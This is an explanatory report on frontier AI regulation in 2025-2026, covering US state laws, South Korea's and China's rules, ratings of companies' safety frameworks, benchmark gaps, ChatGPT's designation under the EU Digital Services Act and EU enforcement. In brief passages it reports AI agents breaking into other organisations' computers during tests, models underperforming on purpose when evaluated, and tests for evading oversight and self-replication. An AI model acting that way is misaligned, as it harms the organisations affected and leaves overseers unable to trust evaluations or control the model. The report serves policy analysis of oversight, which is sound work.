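Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In June 2026, Representatives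 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September goes further on both pre-emption and developers' duties. It would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. There are dozens of AI bills and drafts, including these two, and Bullis (2026) describes several in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.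 Congress had not enacted any general pre-emption by early December 2026, so the state laws stand. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws together a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states.

### South Korea's strict duties and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also called the Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) described the country as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI law. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the act into three tracks: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader obligations for high-impact AI. High-impact AI means systems for sensitive uses such as health care.

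Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties for systems whose training used at least the amount of computation set by decree. The threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in the American states, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. A company whose system meets it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The company must also set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

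Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is much closer in substance to Article 55 of the EU AI Act than to California's SB 53, because it requires a company to reduce risks and not just publish a plan for doing so. The duty also isn't limited to catastrophes, so a company can't ignore a risk because it would harm fewer than 50 people.

South Korea's sanctions are far weaker, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a domestic representative, violating corrective orders and refusing inspections among the grounds for a fine. A company therefore seems to risk a fine for a poor risk assessment only if it ignores a ministry order to improve. The ministry can also suspend a service that it considers a safety threat, which a large developer would fear far more than the fine.

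The duties have applied since January 2026, but even the small fines are on hold for now. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year, which therefore runs until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Accounts differ on what the grace period covers. AlgeriaTech says that it delays only fines and that inspections continue as normal. The US government's International Trade Administration says that the ministry is generally deferring investigations too, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Yoo also reports that the grace period covers investigations.

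### China's checks before launch

China regulates AI based on its influence on the public, with little regard for the computation used in training. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model and uses it only internally, however powerful the model is.

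Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". These phrases come from earlier internet rules and cover services through which people can express views or organise. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, applies them to public chatbots generally. The filing procedure works much like a licence, because a company normally has to complete it before launch and the regulator can reject it.

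*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), issued by a Chinese national standards committee, sets out what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, infringement of business secrets and invasion of privacy. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them at random. It passes if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable.

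The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question about Chinese politics or history. A national standard that takes a similar approach replaced the document in November 2025.

These pass marks are much more precise than anything in the EU's Code or the American laws. They show that a government can set numerical limits when it knows what it wants to measure. But counting unacceptable answers is far easier than estimating the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. The 2024 document tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, though it includes no test for any of these risks.

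China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring and assessment. It leaves the details to other rules and sets no threshold for advanced models. The law therefore imposes no duty comparable to California's framework requirement on a Chinese developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. However, the developer cannot offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until the state has checked its answers.

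### The five laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Risks | Outside check | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | None required; the developer reports how far it used outsiders | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
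| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
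| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Training computation of at least 10^26 operations | Risks throughout the system's life | None required; the ministry receives the results | None fixed in Article 32 | 30 million won, on hold until at least 22 January 2027; the ministry can also suspend a service |
| China, Interim Measures | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Mainly unlawful or harmful content, discrimination and violations of privacy or other rights | State review, normally before launch | Report illegal content; no fixed number of hours | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

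## What developers' assessments have shown in practice, 2025 to 2026

The EU and the three American states all rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves, so their quality matters a great deal. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The report also cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, doing best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting their models' parameters.

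### Twelve frameworks scored by the standards of other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it ignores, 25% for partial coverage, and 100% for exemplary treatment. A company that "may consider" doing something scores lower than one that "will" do it.

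Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These totals look very low, but the researchers chose a demanding standard, and aviation has had decades to develop its practices. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the immaturity of the science can't explain that gap.

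It may explain more of the weakness in risk analysis, where even a company that copied the best practices would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is a serious problem for the Code and the American laws because they leave that choice largely to the companies. Companies also scored between 0% and 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

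Only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four risk areas that the Code makes compulsory. In September 2025, the company had added manipulation, with a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations (Google DeepMind, 2025). Evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had met that threshold.

SaferAI is not entirely neutral. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, led the earlier work that the criteria come from, and SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that ranked third. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for favouritism.

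The scores measure what a company has written down, and its practices can be better or worse than its document. The researchers point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on it, despite having committed to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds. A framework can also score well with thresholds that are far too high, because the researchers checked whether a process existed but not how good it was.

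The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025 instead of the separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" it published that December, because the older document was more comprehensive. This is consistent with the concern that legal duties give developers a reason to promise less, though a single company is weak evidence.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies from A to F. They had evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, collected up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered.

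Each reviewer graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C+ agreed or were deeply divided.

The table shows the two areas most relevant to risk-assessment duties, next to SaferAI's scores. The last column shows averages on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

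| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Index: safety frameworks | Index: risk assessment | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | F | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- | F (0.65) |
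| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F | F (0.33) |

Both studies rate Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI's researchers rated those two almost equally, because Meta described threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind hedged more of its commitments. The Index rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. An official who read only the frameworks could therefore misjudge which company tests its models better.

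The reviewers found three gaps even among the leading companies. No company had run a human uplift study, which directly measures how much a model helps a would-be attacker, on the flagship model that the Index examined. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its evaluations, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that its outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, by which time a dangerous model could already have done harm.

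Mistral's last place is harder to interpret. Mistral has signed the whole Code but has not published a framework. It may have given the AI Office a good one, since the Code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also did not grade compliance with the Code, and gave reviewers a list of relevant provisions from the Code and the American state laws only as background.

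The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping commitments to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Whether Anthropic would pause, for example, now depends partly on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

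Five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached, even as companies were weakening the commitment that would be hardest to keep. The laws may well have encouraged the fuller frameworks, although the Index can't establish the cause.

### Whether public tests cover the four risks

A detailed framework is of little use if the company's tests measure the wrong things. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). More than half came from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and most of the rest came from BBQ, which tests for social bias.

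They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities from the Code it tested, if any. Experts also labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. That is good enough for counts on this scale.

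The researchers then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four compulsory risks:

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions directly about the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
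| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The figure for manipulation is far too high because it includes every question that tests whether a model makes up facts or shows bias, and a model can do both without manipulating anyone. Only 0.3% of the questions test manipulation directly. The figure for loss of control is also too high. Of the 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down.

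So a developer can't satisfy the Code with these six benchmarks. But the study doesn't show that developers lack better tests. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that, according to their survey of company documents, both OpenAI and Anthropic use. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised, often confidential tests from organisations such as METR. The number of questions is also a poor measure of coverage. The 20 simulated networks in the earlier worked example would add very little to a count that includes MMLU's 115,700 questions, but they would be a much better test of whether a model can hack a hospital.

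Researchers have since assembled better public tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 benchmarks, grouped under the Code's four risks. Testing every model under the same conditions makes the results easy to compare, but it may understate what some models can do, since each may need different prompts and tools. A developer could also train its model on the items, because they average fewer than 300 per risk and all come from public benchmarks.

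### Combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has published an outside expert's proposal for using safety benchmarks to decide which models belong in the AI Act's upper tier. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that general ability is an incomplete guide to danger, because a model with mediocre overall scores might still be good at helping with a cyberattack. He therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that would consider both a model's general capabilities and any harmful tendencies the benchmarks reveal.

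Testing would have two stages to keep costs down. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using simulated conversations. Models that scored above a threshold would go on to more expensive tests for specific risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Models intended for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would take these tests whatever their scores. An expert group would set the threshold, and the authorities would update the tests about every six months.

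The proposal would address some of the weaknesses of a threshold based on training computation, but its first stage could miss the models that motivate the proposal. A model with low general scores that was unusually good at hacking would not undergo the cyber tests unless it raised a concern about manipulation or loss of control, or someone intended it for a sensitive use. Adding a few short cyber and biology tests to the first stage would help catch such models.

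Another difficulty is deciding which version of a model to test. Many safety benchmarks measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, so a developer could pass by training the model to refuse. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from the upper tier, so it would presumably want to test a version without them. Testing that version would show what the model can do, but would provide much less information about how it behaves for ordinary users.

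Vanschoren considers the cyber benchmarks fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In one manipulation test, a model tries to persuade another AI to send it money, which may be a poor guide to whether it could persuade a person. For loss of control, he cites METR's measure of the length of task AI agents can complete alone with 50% reliability. An agent that can work alone for a long time would be harder to supervise, but the measure doesn't show whether it would try to escape supervision.

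### GPT-6 Astra and the Code's Commitments 2 to 4

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite describing it as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, and explained the decision publicly (OpenAI, 2026).

Commitment 2 makes cyber offence a compulsory risk, and OpenAI's framework defines a threshold for it. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI also ran alignment evaluations, which bear on loss of control. Manipulation deserves a closer look because SaferAI's researchers found in 2025 that OpenAI's framework did not cover all four risk areas.

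Commitment 3 requires evaluations and an estimate of the risk. OpenAI's partly automated cyber evaluation put Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI also compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke unsafe answers. Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the total risk fell. Suppose Astra gave half as many dangerous answers as Sol, but each was five times as likely to lead to a successful attack. The expected number of successful attacks would then be two and a half times as high. A company therefore has to estimate how much damage the remaining unsafe answers could do, as well as how often the model gives them.

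Under Commitment 4, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI could not argue that Astra was incapable of serious cyberattacks, so it had to justify the release by pointing to safeguards and the model's behavior. The Code allows this because each company decides what its own tiers require. But the company must keep at least one tier that its models have not reached, so if Critical is still the top tier of OpenAI's cyber scale, OpenAI will need to add a higher one.

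The threshold's wording also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, since "many" systems could mean ten or a thousand. An outsider with the same test results might reach a different conclusion.

In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from 2026, Anthropic explicitly rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It raised the rating because recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The Code is meant to produce this kind of revision, but without a probability or a range, readers can't tell how large the change was or how much further the risk would have to rise before Anthropic withheld a model.

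Google's documents follow the Code's sequence most visibly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate steps for identifying a risk, assessing it before safeguards, reducing it, assessing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat modelling, elicitation, independent outside testing and deliberate underperformance by models, which may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use.

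*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares earlier reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and proposes a sensible standard for all these documents. A reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. In practice, outsiders can only partly trace how a company reached its decision.

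The AI Office receives each signatory's full Model Report, so it should be able to trace more of the assessment than public readers can. A gap in a public report doesn't prove that the company's assessment has the same gap. To find out, the AI Office would have to compare the confidential report with the company's test records and with what its executives knew when they approved the release.

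## ChatGPT's duties as a very large search engine, August 2026

OpenAI has to assess GPT-6 Astra because of what the model can do, and from January 2027 it must also assess ChatGPT, the product, because of how many people use it. The second duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines.

### Forty-five million users

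The strictest rules in the DSA apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The threshold does not depend on capability, so a mediocre chatbot with 50 million users could qualify when a much better one with 5 million could not. Reach is also a criterion in the AI Act, but only one of several.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The only other designated search engines are Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. The Commission publishes the companies' own figures without endorsing their methods, but ChatGPT would pass the threshold for designation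 even with a third of the reported users.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while PPC Land gives it as the end of December.

The designation covers OpenAI's own service. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* points out that a business does not gain the same status just by using ChatGPT or connecting its software to OpenAI's models. These rules would therefore not cover the ministry's office assistant from the earlier example, even if it ran on the same model as ChatGPT.

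### What OpenAI must do

Under Article 34, OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by the deadline and repeat it at least once a year. It must also assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks before launching it. The article lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and the pluralism of the media;
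- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence.

The DSA was written with social networks and conventional search engines in mind, so some of these risks look different in a chatbot. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) goes through the list. A social network can show one illegal post to millions of people. ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, so nothing goes viral, but it can adapt instructions for a fraud to what that user already knows. A search engine sends people to several websites, whereas ChatGPT gives them one confident answer, which they may be less inclined to check.

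That single answer is also why media pluralism matters here. Someone who reads a summary of a news story may never visit the newspaper that paid for the reporting. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) cites a finding that chatbot users click through to sources 95.7% less often than users of traditional search. The figure comes via a publishers' trade association, which has an interest in the matter, but even a much smaller drop would hurt newspapers.

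Article 35 then requires OpenAI to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. Like Article 55 of the AI Act, it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

The Commission can still punish a poor assessment. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products on its site. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for model providers. But the Temu case took almost exactly two years from designation to fine. At that pace, a fine for a bad first assessment of ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models it assessed several times.

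An independent auditor must check each year whether OpenAI has met its obligations under the DSA. This is a broader task than the Illinois audit, which mostly establishes whether a developer followed its own framework. However, OpenAI chooses the auditor (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). Under Article 42, the company must publish its risk assessment and the audit report, excluding confidential material, within three months of receiving the audit report, whereas the Code requires it to publish at most a summary.

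Outside researchers also get a right to data, which they don't have under the AI Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two forms of access. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study the listed risks or check whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Others, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can use the service's publicly accessible data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the vetted route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

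Public access will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because almost everything on ChatGPT happens in private conversations. Researchers will depend on the vetted route, which has started slowly. Germany's national regulator had received eight requests by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land.

Two further duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. OpenAI must offer at least one way of recommending content without profiling the user. Switching off ChatGPT's memory might be enough, but Olaizola Rosenblat points out that a user can reveal an illness, a job and a political opinion within one conversation, and ChatGPT will use all of it in later answers. The company must also keep a public archive of advertisements, which it began showing in Europe a week before the designation. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" about the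 conversations in which their products might be relevant. Publishing the hints would show whether a company had asked to advertise to people describing their symptoms. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to publish them, because the archive rule covers advertisements aimed at groups of people and the hints describe topics.

### Search engine, platform or both?

ChatGPT easily had enough users to count as very large, so the only question was what kind of service it is. Under Article 3(j) of the DSA, a service is a search engine if people can use it to search "in principle, all websites" for information on any subject, and the results can be "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT clearly meets this definition when it searches the web. It looks for information across the internet and gives links, and the definition does not require a ranked list. Some websites block ChatGPT,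 but Google doesn't index every page either. A recital of the AI Act also mentions chatbots that search the web as a way of providing a search engine.

They go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from memory, because a model's parameters store a compressed version of much of the internet and so do the same job as an index. This is the weakest part of their case. A model that finished training months ago may hold information from many websites, but it is not searching them, and the same reasoning would make any chatbot trained on much of the internet a search engine. The legal scholar Joan Barata had objected in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are search, unless one stretches the term beyond recognition.

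To count as a platform, ChatGPT must be a hosting service, meaning that it stores information that users provide and want stored. Earlier scholars doubted that chatbots qualify, because the model, not the user, writes the answers. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users provide the questions, which ChatGPT must store to keep a conversation going.

A platform must also make that information available to the public. Private conversations don't meet this requirement and, in their view, neither do conversations that users share by link, since nobody can search for them within ChatGPT. "Custom GPTs" do meet it. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for others to find. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether 45 million Europeans use them, so the Commission would have had trouble designating ChatGPT on this basis.

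Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT is a hybrid and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both kinds of service. The Commission also called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", but classified it only as a search engine. OpenAI did not contest the classification. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers it defensible and expects other chatbots with similar search functions to be classified the same way once they have enough users.

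The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests a reason for not calling ChatGPT a platform. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal material that their users upload, unless they know about it and fail to act. The platform label might have helped OpenAI argue that the chatbot's answers are also someone else's material. That risk is real but easy to overstate, because OpenAI would still have to persuade a court that users had provided text that its own model wrote.

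*Beyond Intermediaries* (Bassini and Palumbo, Verfassungsblog, 2026) proposes giving chatbot companies more favourable liability rules in exchange for binding duties to manage risk. The large companies already have those duties, so the EU would give up a lot for little in return.

### Emotional dependence and other gaps

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night, tells it things she tells nobody else and gradually stops seeing her friends. ChatGPT never searches the web during these conversations. Does OpenAI have to assess the risk of this happening?

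On a narrow reading, the duties do not cover a user who isn't searching for anything, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The Next Web reports that Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, named emotional dependence and addictive design as risks that the strongest duties miss. The designation also leaves ChatGPT outside the DSA's ban on manipulative interface design, because that ban, in Article 25, applies to online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks* proposes a new legal category for chatbots that would extend the ban to them.

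There is a good argument that the duties extend beyond ChatGPT's search function. Article 34 covers the service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one. The same software decides when to search, chooses the sources and writes the answer, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could assess search alone. The Commission's announcement also lists risks to minors and mental well-being among those to assess. However, the Commission has excluded part of a service before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages.

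Mast noted on 2 September that the Commission had published only a press release with a few lines of reasoning, not the decision itself. Until the Commission clarifies the scope, OpenAI has some freedom to choose the interpretation that suits it.

The gap matters because this kind of use is common. Goutbeek (2026) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT and that surveys suggest a significant share of them rely on it for emotional support. He recommends addressing the problem in the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission was expected to propose in late 2026.

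The AI Act is unlikely to fill the gap. Signatories of the Code have to consider damage to public mental health, but can drop it if the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. It may not be, since people have become attached to much simpler chatbots. Many useful safeguards are also in the product, not the model. Bassini and Palumbo give the example of a user who talks about self-harm. Training can make the model respond better, but only the application can display a warning, end the session or contact emergency services.

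### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act and the DSA both require companies to assess "systemic risks", but they mean different things by the term. Under the AI Act, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The DSA never defines the term, as CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, points out. Instead, it lists the harms that a very large service must consider.

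Suppose 10 million people in a country use ChatGPT, and a tenth of them ask it how to vote by post. In 3% of cases, ChatGPT finds an outdated web page and gives the wrong deadline. That misleads 30,000 people, which could decide a close election. OpenAI has to assess this risk under the DSA, even though nobody intended any harm, and might reduce it by taking deadlines only from the electoral authority. The risk probably isn't systemic under the AI Act, because weaker models make the same mistake more often.

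Suppose that a campaign uses the model to write a million emails to voters, each with a false claim tailored to the recipient. This is harmful manipulation, a risk that every signatory of the Code must assess. The DSA applies less clearly, because the voters never open ChatGPT. Under the DSA, OpenAI has to consider the emails only if writing them counts as a use of the service that the Commission designated.

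A voter might also discuss the candidates with ChatGPT, without any web search, and come to believe several false things. Nobody was trying to manipulate him, so the Code's compulsory category may not apply, and on the narrow reading the DSA doesn't either.

So neither law can replace the other, though the AI Act partly allows one assessment to serve for both. Under Recital 118, a company that builds a model into a very large platform or search engine and complies with the DSA's risk rules is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption does not cover significant risks that the DSA leaves out, so OpenAI could perhaps use it for some risks to elections, but hardly for the risk that a model escapes human control. The recital contains no presumption that complying with the AI Act satisfies the DSA.

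The Commission supervises OpenAI under both laws, and its officials would learn more from reading the two assessments together. The Model Report should show how persuasive a model can be when testers push it to its limits. Without it, officials might not realise how much more persuasive the next model will be. The DSA assessment should add how many people ask ChatGPT about elections and what it tells them.

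## EU enforcement and the dispute over unreleased models, July to December 2026

During the first year of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the AI Office could ask developers to cooperate but could not punish them. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate breaches and fine companies for them. By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Lawyers soon disagreed over whether the Act covers such tests.

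### From a request for information to a fine

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it entrusts the work to the AI Office. A national authority can ask the Commission to act.

If the AI Office suspected that the laboratory from the earlier examples had underestimated what criminals can do with its coding model, it would normally start by requesting information. If the laboratory does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the laboratory for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

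If the answers leave doubts, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the parameters and the servers that run the model, up to the level of access the laboratory's own employees have. It can also make the laboratory switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the laboratory could otherwise see which attacks they try and train the model to resist those.

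Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert. This is probably sensible, because few organisations can test a frontier model and many of them have worked for developers.

If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, the Commission can require the laboratory to reduce the risk. The laboratory may offer commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding. More drastically, the Commission can have the model restricted from sale in the EU, withdrawn from the market or recalled.

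The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the Commission could fine it up to €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If it closes a case without a fine, it can reopen it later, for example if the company supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

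If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. To do this, it needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can do. The first claim conflicts with the procedural regulation. He also doubts that a restriction would achieve much if people could still get the model on the internet. This doubt is better founded, because the Commission has no practical way to recall a model's parameters once the developer has published them.

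### The first requests and the people behind them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Within two days, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Office had sent requests. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

The Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some other developers of such models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

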